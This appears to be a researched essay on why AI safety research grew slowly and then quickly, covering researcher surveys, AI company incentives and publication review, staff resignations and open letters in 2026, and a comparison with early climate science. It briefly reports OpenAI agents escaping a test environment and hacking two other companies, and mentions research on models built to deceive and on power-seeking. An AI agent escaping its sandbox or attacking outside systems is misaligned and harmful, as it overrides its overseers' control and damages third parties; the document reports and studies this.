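| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 69% | 70% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | About 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

The 2019 figures are the least comparable. That survey defined safety more broadly, as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operators intend. Under this definition, 15% of respondents chose "very familiar (worked on the topic)", at a time when hardly any conference papers were about safety in the narrower sense. But the 2022 survey went back to the 2016 wording and found 69% support for safety research, so support must really have grown between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and Hinton's warning.

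Support for safety research and forecasts about AI changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, many more researchers came to support safety research, while their forecasts barely changed. Then, in little over a year, the forecast date for machines that can do everything became 13 years earlier, but support for safety research rose by only one point. If researchers had wanted safety work mainly because they thought AGI was near, support should have risen as forecasts shortened.

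Answers to the question about priority are hard to compare across years because it asks whether safety should get more attention than it gets now. Safety research expanded between 2022 and 2023, so a researcher who gave the same answer in both years may have wanted more total safety research in 2023.

Other answers in the 2023 survey also don't suggest that researchers had become much more worried. The average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. When asked directly about AI causing extinction or a similar permanent loss of human power, respondents gave an average of 15.7% in 2022, when only 149 people answered, and 16.2% in 2023. In the threshold model, private opinion can stay the same while public speech increases sharply, and that seems to be roughly what happened in 2023.

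Scepticism about people who worried about AI risk had also survived. In the same survey, 55% of respondents thought that concerns about future risks from AI were to a large extent or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A student who read the extinction statement that spring still had some reason to worry about what an ordinary reviewer or hiring committee thought of it.

### Agreeing with the concern and acting on it

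*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a later and much smaller survey, suggests why so many researchers can support safety research without doing any. It received answers from 111 people with ML experience, about 10% of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% also agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. These people may see concern as a professional duty, like supporting research ethics, that they can approve of and leave to others.

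Many also knew little about the subject. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like survival and resources. Less knowledgeable respondents tended to be less worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% believed we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

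Severin Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain some of that correlation. Respondents' views hardly changed after they read a short passage by Russell or one of three other writers. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Vael Gates's interviews seemed to change more minds, perhaps because an interviewer can answer a person's own objections.

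The sample was probably more concerned about AI risk than researchers in general, since about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that by the mid-2020s many frightened researchers were just waiting for permission to enter AI safety.

The most sceptical-looking result comes from a University College London team that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3% named existential risk. She concludes that researchers care much more about how people use AI today.

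An open question measures what comes to mind first. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in 30 years may still write "misinformation" because it is already happening. So the 3% figure doesn't contradict the surveys in which the median researcher gave extinction a 5% chance. No other worry dominated either, since the most common one, malicious use, reached only 10.6%.

The result also depends on how the team grouped the answers. Of the researchers, 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, 1.6% unspecified safety fears, and 1.0% loss of human agency or meaning. One answer in the safety category was that AGI is approaching and we are not ready. If these groups overlapped little, about 10% of researchers named a concern close to those of AI safety, nearly as many as named malicious use.

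Even 3.4% is about 126 people in this one survey, more than were working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide in 2021. A young field can grow very quickly by recruiting from a small minority while the typical researcher's opinion stays the same. This limits what survey averages can show about why people entered.

### Did jobs and money come first?

The field might have grown simply because jobs became available to people who were already concerned about AI safety. Few people can work on a problem full-time unless somebody pays them, and most estimates of the field's size are counts of staff. Students also consider job prospects when they choose a thesis topic. In 2016, a student who specialised in safety could hope for perhaps a dozen employers, and by 2025 there were several times as many.

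If new openings caused the speed-up, entry should have followed them, starting with students and recent graduates, who have the least income to give up. Young people did make up most of the field in the 2024 alignment survey. But Open Philanthropy had been offering large grants and PhD funding for several years by 2020, when the field was still tiny. Growth should also have slowed when FTX, a major donor, collapsed, but the field kept growing.

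Donors and employers had trouble finding suitable people until around 2022, when a shortage of posts seems to have become the limit on the field's growth. Money therefore helps explain how fast the field could grow once many people wanted to join, but it explains much less about why they became interested.

The effect of jobs is also hard to separate from the effect of more capable AI. Companies hired safety staff to work on language models they were already selling, and Coefficient Giving expanded its technical grants after better models made experiments easier. Some of the apparent effect of money is probably a delayed effect of better models.

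### Who came after 2023

Safety's share of conference papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, but we can't use this rise to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the public warnings. Conferences stop taking submissions months before they meet, so researchers had submitted nearly all the papers accepted in 2023 before the extinction statement. 2024 was the first year in which almost all the papers came after both ChatGPT's release and the statement.

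The career stage of the people who entered should be more informative. In the entry model, a fall in stigma increases entry most among people in mid-career. If the events of 2023 had removed a large penalty, many experienced researchers without tenure should have entered. But in late 2025, safety organisations were still complaining about a shortage of such people. The low pay and short contracts of fellowships may have kept some out, and others may have taken up safety topics without leaving their departments. Most safety papers at the main conferences now come from people with no visible tie to the field's organisations, but nobody has recorded their career stages.

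The best-known senior entrants had little to fear from colleagues. Vincent Conitzer, a Carnegie Mellon professor known for his work on game theory and collective decisions, has increasingly turned to alignment. Andrew Saxe, a professor of theoretical neuroscience and ML in London, helps edit the Alignment Journal. Daniel Murfet gave up tenure, which suggests he was motivated by strong concern rather than relief that the topic had become respectable. But journals choose editors partly for their standing, so the Alignment Journal's board is a poor place to look for mid-career researchers.

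Tsimerman's case is consistent with any of the explanations. By the time he won the Fields Medal, AI had become good enough at mathematics to impress a mathematician, Hinton and Bengio had been warning about extinction for three years, and a large donor was eager to fund his institute. His reputation as a mathematician also protected him if anyone thought the subject foolish.

### "Doomer" as an insult

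People of similar standing immediately disputed the warnings of 2023. The Logic's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* reported that Yann LeCun, who shares the credit for deep learning with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng had pushed back against talk of extinction. An executive at a Canadian AI company objected that inciting fear was no solution. Students could find famous researchers on either side, which made it harder to call the concern ignorant but didn't settle whether it was right.

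Many critics now object to the field's priorities. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes Bengio warning researchers that AI systems might one day deceive their creators, and an observer complaining that he ignored the fake videos already affecting public debate. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" In 2013, the colleagues who thought Krueger was crazy probably saw no need to argue against him in a keynote.

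A new kind of stigma has developed in Silicon Valley. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers about their beliefs, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that people there use "doomer" almost as a slur. The word suggests a timid pessimist who would have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution. People admire those who found companies with shocking slogans, such as a promise to automate all human labour. Sun thinks this steers impressionable young people away from safety work and towards making AI more capable.

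The stigma of being called a "doomer" differs from the eye-rolling that Shane Legg remembered. In the 2000s, people looked foolish for believing that very powerful AI was possible. The people who now say "doomer" often share that belief and are building such AI. Better AI removed the old stigma, but it can't remove this one the same way, and may strengthen it by making the alternative careers more exciting.

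Sun also thinks technical safety research has escaped much of the damage, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have raised the alarm. If she is right, the label is applied mostly to people who want to regulate AI or slow it down, and interpretability researchers can avoid it by talking about their methods. She bases this on conversations, many of them off the record, within a small circle in San Francisco. Applications to MATS continued to rise through the summer of 2026, but those figures don't include people the label deterred from applying.

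Even senior safety staff can still face a backlash for saying what they think. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw his post, made weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public, as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing. Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive had given similar estimates. Critics questioned Hubinger's judgement and motives, but few seem to have found it strange for an AI researcher to hold such a view.

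## How do AI companies' incentives shape safety research and who stays?

Evan Hubinger posted his estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. AI companies offer safety researchers the highest pay and access to the newest models. They also choose most of the projects, decide which results staff may publish, and pay partly in shares.

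### Which topics companies favour

Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to the one topic it fitted best, then checked the sorting with a language model.

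They also judged how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

| Topic | Papers | Main effects on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | 31 | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Impresses technical recruits; may help in designing models |
| Robustness | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures; access to higher-stakes markets |
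| Safety tests | 9 | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design, such as systems with mathematical proofs of safety | 2 | Little benefit for years |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms, which are models built to misbehave | 1 | Risk of bad publicity, regulation and lawsuits |
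| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Hard to say which company is to blame for a failure |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Matters mainly to experts |

The top four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have an obvious use for most of that work. Even within research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods they could use immediately over debate, which might need years of research.

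AI companies can have an incentive to avoid a safety topic, as they do with model organisms. In this research, people train a simple model to misbehave, for example by deceiving people, and then test whether safety methods correct it. The results could give a government a reason to regulate. If a product later does harm, a court could also treat the research as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, safety by design and interactions between AI systems unless outsiders paid for the work.

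Incentives don't explain everything in the table. Honest models would be very valuable commercially, yet the topic has only three papers. Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms despite the risks to their employer. The search method also partly explains the zero for interactions between AI systems, because it missed relevant DeepMind papers whose titles lacked the search terms or whose first authors worked elsewhere.

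*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a newer and broader count, adds Meta and Microsoft and compares the five companies with six leading American universities. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI it covers, from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. It credits joint papers to each institution in proportion to its number of authors. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so companies weren't neglecting the subject as a whole.

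The companies and universities studied different risks. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release, while research on bias had become largely academic. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a product. Dividing their counts by each group's total output shows that 0.5% of company papers covered misinformation, compared with 1.5% of university papers. Accuracy, which customers want, was covered in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Only about 0.4% of each group's papers covered persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour.

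Universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial motives can't directly explain why they neglected persuasion too. They may have lacked the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data that scientists need to study their products and pay for much of the research. A company can therefore influence what outsiders study without directing them. The safety field's ideas may also matter. *Whose Safety?* reports that only 11% of safety papers at ten conferences, from authors of every kind, mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

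### Who approves a paper?

Both counts miss work that companies don't publish. According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI began tightening control over what staff could publish around 2022, as they started to commercialise their models. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but thought that would probably be harder now.

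A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about its quality. Researchers learned to anticipate these comments. Someone who expects the company to block a paper has little reason to spend months on it, so review can stop work on a topic without rejecting any papers. A former researcher there also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

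These accounts are anonymous, may come from the same person and concern one company. The employee asked for anonymity out of fear of professional retaliation, which is some evidence that former staff don't feel safe speaking openly. There are also good reasons to withhold some safety research. A paper on how to defend a model may help people attack it, and a method that makes models safer may help competitors improve theirs. Some research also goes unpublished because the researchers don't want to write a paper.

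Publication counts can't show how much research companies suppress. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but its staff were also moving from pure research to work on the Gemini models. Companies do release some embarrassing findings. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But an attack on outsiders would have been difficult to keep quiet.

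A researcher whose company doesn't approve their best work for publication has less to show a university hiring committee, so each unpublished year makes it harder to return to academia. Outsiders may also discount the papers that do appear. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several experts doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, though industry has data and talent that universities lack.

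### Why did interpretability become so popular?

Mechanistic interpretability was the companies' second most common topic. Anthropic published 12 of the papers, roughly two thirds. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's own values and history more than commercial incentives that all companies share.

Employers, students and funders each have reasons to encourage the others. Good interpretability papers help a company attract technical staff. Students who hope to work there study interpretability, which gives academics and funders reasons to join in, and Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have joked about those reasons. Each new student makes the field look more established to the next, whether or not the research makes AI safer. Dan Hendrycks's complaint that the enthusiasm for interpretability came from Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers therefore deserves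 attention.

But interpretability was already popular before Anthropic existed. *Whose Safety?* found that it made up 56% of safety papers in 2020, the year before the company opened, and 33% in 2025. (The paper puts most robustness research in a separate category.) The number of interpretability papers still grew from about 19 to about 420, because the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282. Other safety topics grew faster, so interpretability did not crowd them out. But interpretability research could have shifted towards the mechanistic kind that Anthropic favours, which these totals would not show.

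A better argument for interpretability than its popularity is that researchers could use it to check whether other safety methods have changed the model itself or only its visible behaviour. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues located concepts such as deception, unsafe code and power-seeking inside a medium-sized language model, then changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them, though they acknowledged that significant limitations remained. These changes show that the method found something real in the model, but a deceptive plan might not depend on any concept the researchers had found.

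Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work. A large employer can evidently change direction while many students are still entering the field, and much of the harm falls on those who specialised to get a job there.

### Does safety work make models more capable?

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of safety research that improved a product. Usually, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers developed the method as a safety technique, but it also taught models to respond to what a user is asking instead of just predicting the next words. Delaney and colleagues consider this its largest benefit to companies. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

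Safety tests can have a similar effect. Testers may give a model extra training or tools to find out whether it could do something dangerous, and what they learn may help someone build a better AI agent. A test also gives developers a score to improve. Interpretability might help engineers design stronger models, though nobody knows which improvements it would lead to. Other safety research can make models perform worse. A model that avoids acquiring power may be worse at managing a supply chain, and a more robust model may have lower peak performance because it is more cautious.

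These examples show that safety research can speed up AI progress, but not by how much. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots had a strong reason to look for a way to make models follow instructions, and might have started training models with human feedback a year or two later without safety researchers. No study has estimated that delay.

A reputation for safety can also help a company recruit people to build more powerful models. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its safety reputation. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had done the same work at OpenAI, so Anthropic's reputation probably changed which company he helped more than how much he contributed to AI progress.

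### Shares, silence and the OpenAI departures

Companies pay staff partly in shares that vest (become the employee's own) only after a period of service. This gives staff a financial reason to stay until the shares vest and to avoid saying anything that might lower the shares' value.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then moved to Anthropic, another AI company, to continue working on AI-assisted safety research.

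The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it soon released most former employees from the promise. But a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, so the silence of people who left OpenAI before then is poor evidence that they were satisfied with its approach to safety.

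In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks from AI. Six of them signed anonymously.

### The resignations of 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested. The company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Giving up the shares made his warning more believable, because he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's value rose.

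He said his colleagues at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation. Those at Anthropic, he said, understood the risks but were locked in a race because they believed no competitor would behave as responsibly. He considered Anthropic's safety work sincere, but said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in early October. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this approach "guarantees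 periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures.

Robinson's criticism carries more weight because he helped run the process he was criticising. He said he was among the longest-serving people at OpenAI, which partly reflects how fast the company has hired but also suggests that few of its safety staff saw how it worked before ChatGPT.

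Employees still have some reason to fear speaking out. Bot Mutiny mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a dismissal is meant to punish a real leak or to discourage criticism, and colleagues may become more cautious either way. Former employees also face attacks from outside. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026), an advocate on the side being accused, describes a wave of social media accounts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and argues that industry insiders are amplifying it.

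Some people at Anthropic spoke openly and stayed. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, both publicly agreed with Coxon. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, Anthropic has not been driving out the people who worry most. Concerned people may also be less willing to leave once they are senior and have more influence to lose.

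### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed hacking by its agents, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These tools would make it possible to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

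SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. Parmy Olson had earlier found about 373 safety staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Even allowing for the other companies involved, most signatories probably worked on something other than safety, so concern extended beyond the safety teams.

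AI company employees needed little courage to sign the open letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI supporting its aim. The letter asked governments to act and left the companies free to carry on in the meantime. The signatures therefore can't show that staff had become less afraid of retaliation since 2024, when almost half the signatories of a letter criticising AI companies hid their names.

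Another letter is better evidence that employees will oppose their employers' commercial interests. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged the companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

### Stay or leave?

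Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. The companies' leaders say shareholders and competitors leave them little choice, but he thinks they and their staff do have a choice. He also warned employees about the motivated reasoning he had recognised in himself.

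Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in recruiting them. Canada and Germany had just promised more than $200 million to his nonprofit, LawZero, and he told readers that LawZero lacked time and "people like you".

Many company researchers think that leaving would make things worse. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes some of Benton's former colleagues as feeling trapped, because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

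The strength of the replacement argument depends on who would get the job. Suppose a safety researcher finds ten serious faults a year and the replacement would find seven. If the researcher leaves, three fewer faults are found each year, not ten. The loss is greater when an experienced researcher leaves, because the field has few of them. For someone like Coxon, who made models more capable, being hard to replace is a reason to leave, because the departure would slow the company down. Bengio's appeal covers both safety researchers and employees who make models more capable, but it is much stronger for the latter.

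The writer Scott Alexander has defended staying as part of a broader strategy. He opposes what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to *Contra Scott on SURA* by Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer and release it only when a reckless competitor is about to catch up. Buterin objects that in practice this amounts to racing ahead because "we are the good guys". The plan also requires the careful company to stop and use its lead to work on safety, although each month of delay would cost it money.

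Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a coordinated global pause. Alexander therefore disagrees with his critics less than it seems. Mowshowitz thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views and calls for regulation from lawmakers. But it was persuasive partly because Hubinger and Marks could confirm what he said, since they still worked at the company. If every worried employee had already left, the company could have dismissed him more easily.

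There is little evidence that safety staff can stop a company from doing something profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in summer 2026. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among employees, while Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI's pause. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

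Benton chose to leave the company but stay in AI safety, and was about to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of companies' AI systems. The public can't see what happens inside the companies, and Benton hopes independent checks will change their incentives. But outside testers have their own incentives, and Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may prefer to work with evaluators whose tests are easier to pass.

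## How did early climate science attract researchers?

Before AI safety, climate science studied a danger that a profitable industry was creating. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide (CO2) to the air, where it traps heat. Research on this effect took about fifty years to become a career, from the late 1930s to around 1990. Like AI safety researchers, climate researchers needed money, journals, jobs and the respect of colleagues, so their history can help test explanations for AI safety's slow start.

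### A steam engineer's spare time

In February 1938, a 40-year-old steam engineer named Guy Callendar told Britain's Royal Meteorological Society that people were warming the planet by burning fuel. *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (Callendar, 1938) estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of CO2 to the air in half a century, and that about three quarters of it had stayed there. Callendar calculated that this should warm the world by 0.03°C per decade. He also worked through the records of 147 weather stations by hand and found that the land had warmed about twice that fast.

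George Simpson, who was soon to head the society, called the link between CO2 and temperature "rather a coincidence". According to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*, he also implied that a non-specialist couldn't understand the atmosphere well enough to do such calculations. Callendar had a certificate from an engineering college and did his climate research at home. He published nearly three dozen more papers on the subject. In 1960 he listed reasons why leading climate scientists disliked his theory, ending with "They did not think of it themselves!" Other scientists had hardly cited his first paper by the time he died in 1964.

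Callendar fits the entry model's prediction that outsiders come first. His biographer, James Rodger Fleming, describes him as one of Britain's leading steam engineers, so neither his income nor his standing depended on meteorologists. Unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky, though, he published in the meteorologists' own journal, which printed his critics' comments alongside the paper. He also didn't fear the warming he had found, because he expected it to help farmers in the north and keep the glaciers from returning.

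Some of the criticism was reasonable. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) notes that the reviewers questioned Callendar's radiation physics and the accuracy of his CO2 data, and that most scientists dismissed his explanation until there were better measurements of how CO2 absorbs infrared light. He was also slightly lucky, since natural causes probably contributed to the warming he detected and made it easier to see. His temperature series has held up well, with a correlation of 0.81 with a modern reconstruction for the same years.

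### Why the professionals stayed away

Callendar had few competitors because climatology was a dull profession. According to the historian Spencer Weart in the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025), most climatologists in the middle of the twentieth century compiled averages of temperature and rainfall for farmers planning crops and engineers designing dams. Universities that employed climatologists usually put them in the geography department.

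These climatologists had a professional reason to think of climate as fixed. Dam builders, for example, wanted to know the largest flood to expect in a hundred years, and climatologists could estimate that from past records only if the future resembled the past. A changing climate would have made such estimates, their main product, less useful. They also had little evidence of change, because accurate records seldom went back more than about fifty years.

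Earlier work had also given the study of climate change a poor reputation. Scientists had announced many weather cycles, often linked to sunspots, and each had turned out to be spurious. Every expert on the ice ages seemed to have their own theory, usually backed by few calculations. Human-level AI had a similar problem in the 2000s, after decades of failed forecasts. However, Weart's account gives little sign that colleagues mocked people for believing in warming. Ambitious scientists had better things to do than spend years on a question that looked unanswerable and would matter, if at all, to distant generations.

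### Money meant for something else

In the first half of the twentieth century, hardly any institution paid for research on climate change. That changed after the Second World War, mostly by accident. Weart's *Government* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) describes how the US Navy and other military services began to fund basic science on a large scale. They wanted useful discoveries and a supply of friendly experts, and they particularly favoured research on the oceans and atmosphere, where their ships and aircraft operated.

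The Navy paid physicist Gilbert Plass's group at Johns Hopkins University to study how infrared light passes through air, which matters for heat-seeking missiles. Plass read about the old, discredited theory that CO2 had caused the ice ages and began calculating the gas's effects as a sideline. He wrote up the results in the evenings after moving to the aircraft company Lockheed. His work revived the theory in 1956, and he never had to persuade a funder that global warming was worth studying.

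Charles David Keeling also started with money meant for another purpose. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the California Institute of Technology who loved the outdoors and chose topics that let him work there. In 1954 his research director, Samuel Epstein, asked a foundation set up by car and oil companies to pay for measurements of CO2 around California. The foundation focused on Los Angeles smog. Epstein mentioned in the application that changes in CO2 might affect the climate and prove important to civilisation, but Weart doubts that this influenced the decision (*Money for Keeling*, American Institute of Physics, 2024).

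In Scandinavia, a network of 15 stations recorded CO2 levels that fluctuated from day to day. Keeling built a more precise instrument, took it to remote places and repeatedly measured nearly the same level, about 310 parts per million. If clean air had such a stable level, researchers could track whether it rose.

The opportunity came with the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month programme in 1957–58 with a lot of new government money. CO2 was a low priority, but Roger Revelle, a senior oceanographer at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and Harry Wexler, a research chief at the US Weather Bureau, secured a little of the money and hired Keeling. He persuaded Wexler to buy expensive instruments that could record CO2 continuously, although most of his seniors thought them unnecessary. He installed them in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and in 1960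 published evidence that the CO2 level was rising.

### Twenty years of nearly running out

The measurements cost roughly $100,000 a year in the early 1960s and never much more than $200,000. Even so, they nearly ended several times.

| Date | Threat | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The Geophysical Year's money ran low | Hans Suess, a colleague, gave up about $10,000 meant for his own research; the National Science Foundation (NSF) then took over |
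| 1963–64 | Congress cut science budgets | Keeling and his allies got emergency money from the NSF, after a gap in the record |
| 1970–73 | More cuts, including at Mauna Loa | A new federal agency for the oceans and atmosphere (NOAA) took over the observatory as public concern for the environment grew |
| Early 1981 | The NSF decided to stop paying for "routine" measurements | The director of Scripps appealed to the Department of Energy |
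| Later in 1981 | The Reagan administration planned to end the department's CO2 monitoring | A congressional hearing and press coverage embarrassed the administration |
| 2013 | Budget cuts | Keeling's son Ralph, who had taken over, raised money from the public online |

NSF officials mostly accepted that the measurements were sound. They objected that the agency existed to pay for new ideas that scientists could publish in leading journals, and extending the same curve by another year didn't seem to qualify. At one point they asked Keeling to separate his basic research from his routine monitoring so that another agency could pay for the monitoring, but he never replied. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* adds that the programme once had to produce two discoveries a year to receive support.

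Some of Keeling's trouble was personal. He insisted on the highest precision and complained loudly when money ran short, and some officials would have liked to monitor CO2 without him. According to Scripps, he found it easier to get good reviews from other scientists than to cope with changes in what the agencies wanted. Still, a system that rewards novelty nearly ended one of the most important series of measurements in science, even if no one thought the subject foolish.

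### Journals and jobs

In the 1970s, researchers interested in climate change belonged to a dozen disciplines with different journals, methods and meetings. A scientist who crossed between them took a risk. Jack Eddy, a solar physicist who took up climate studies in that decade, recalled that in a new field "your degree means nothing and your name is not recognized."

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider became founding editor of the journal *Climatic Change* in 1977. He later said he did it "to spite my institute director", who had warned him that interdisciplinary work would hurt his career. This is more direct evidence of career pressure than most of what survives from AI safety's early years, though the warning was about crossing disciplines, not concern about warming. Schneider went on to become one of the best-known climate scientists.

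The journal *Climatic Change* helped people who studied, for example, the effects of warming on ecosystems. But climate science already had good places to publish. The historian Weart counted where the papers in his bibliography had appeared. For 1960–1980, *Science* accounted for 23% and *Nature* for 10%. For the next twenty years, they had about 25% each, against 7% for *Climatic Change*. Weart was looking for important papers, so his list probably favours famous journals. Still, a young climate researcher with a striking result could publish it in a journal that hiring committees would notice.

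Early climate researchers mostly held jobs in neighbouring professions such as meteorology. During the Second World War, one department at the University of Chicago trained some 1,700 military meteorologists, and afterwards airlines, television stations and the armed forces all needed weather experts. Universities expanded their meteorology departments to train them. A professor in such a department could spend part of the week on climate change without leaving the profession or asking permission.

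Building computer climate models required larger institutions. In 1960 Congress funded the National Center for Atmospheric Research, run by a group of 14 universities, with money for modelling in its budget from the start. NOAA, founded in 1970, had a modelling laboratory at Princeton. Syukuro Manabe, who worked there, shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research. Government weapons laboratories also employed atmospheric scientists. In 1975 Michael MacCracken, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, wrote a letter urging energy officials to take CO2 seriously. The letter helped bring about a federal CO2 research programme. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s* follows that programme from its launch in 1978 to its sudden end in 1981.

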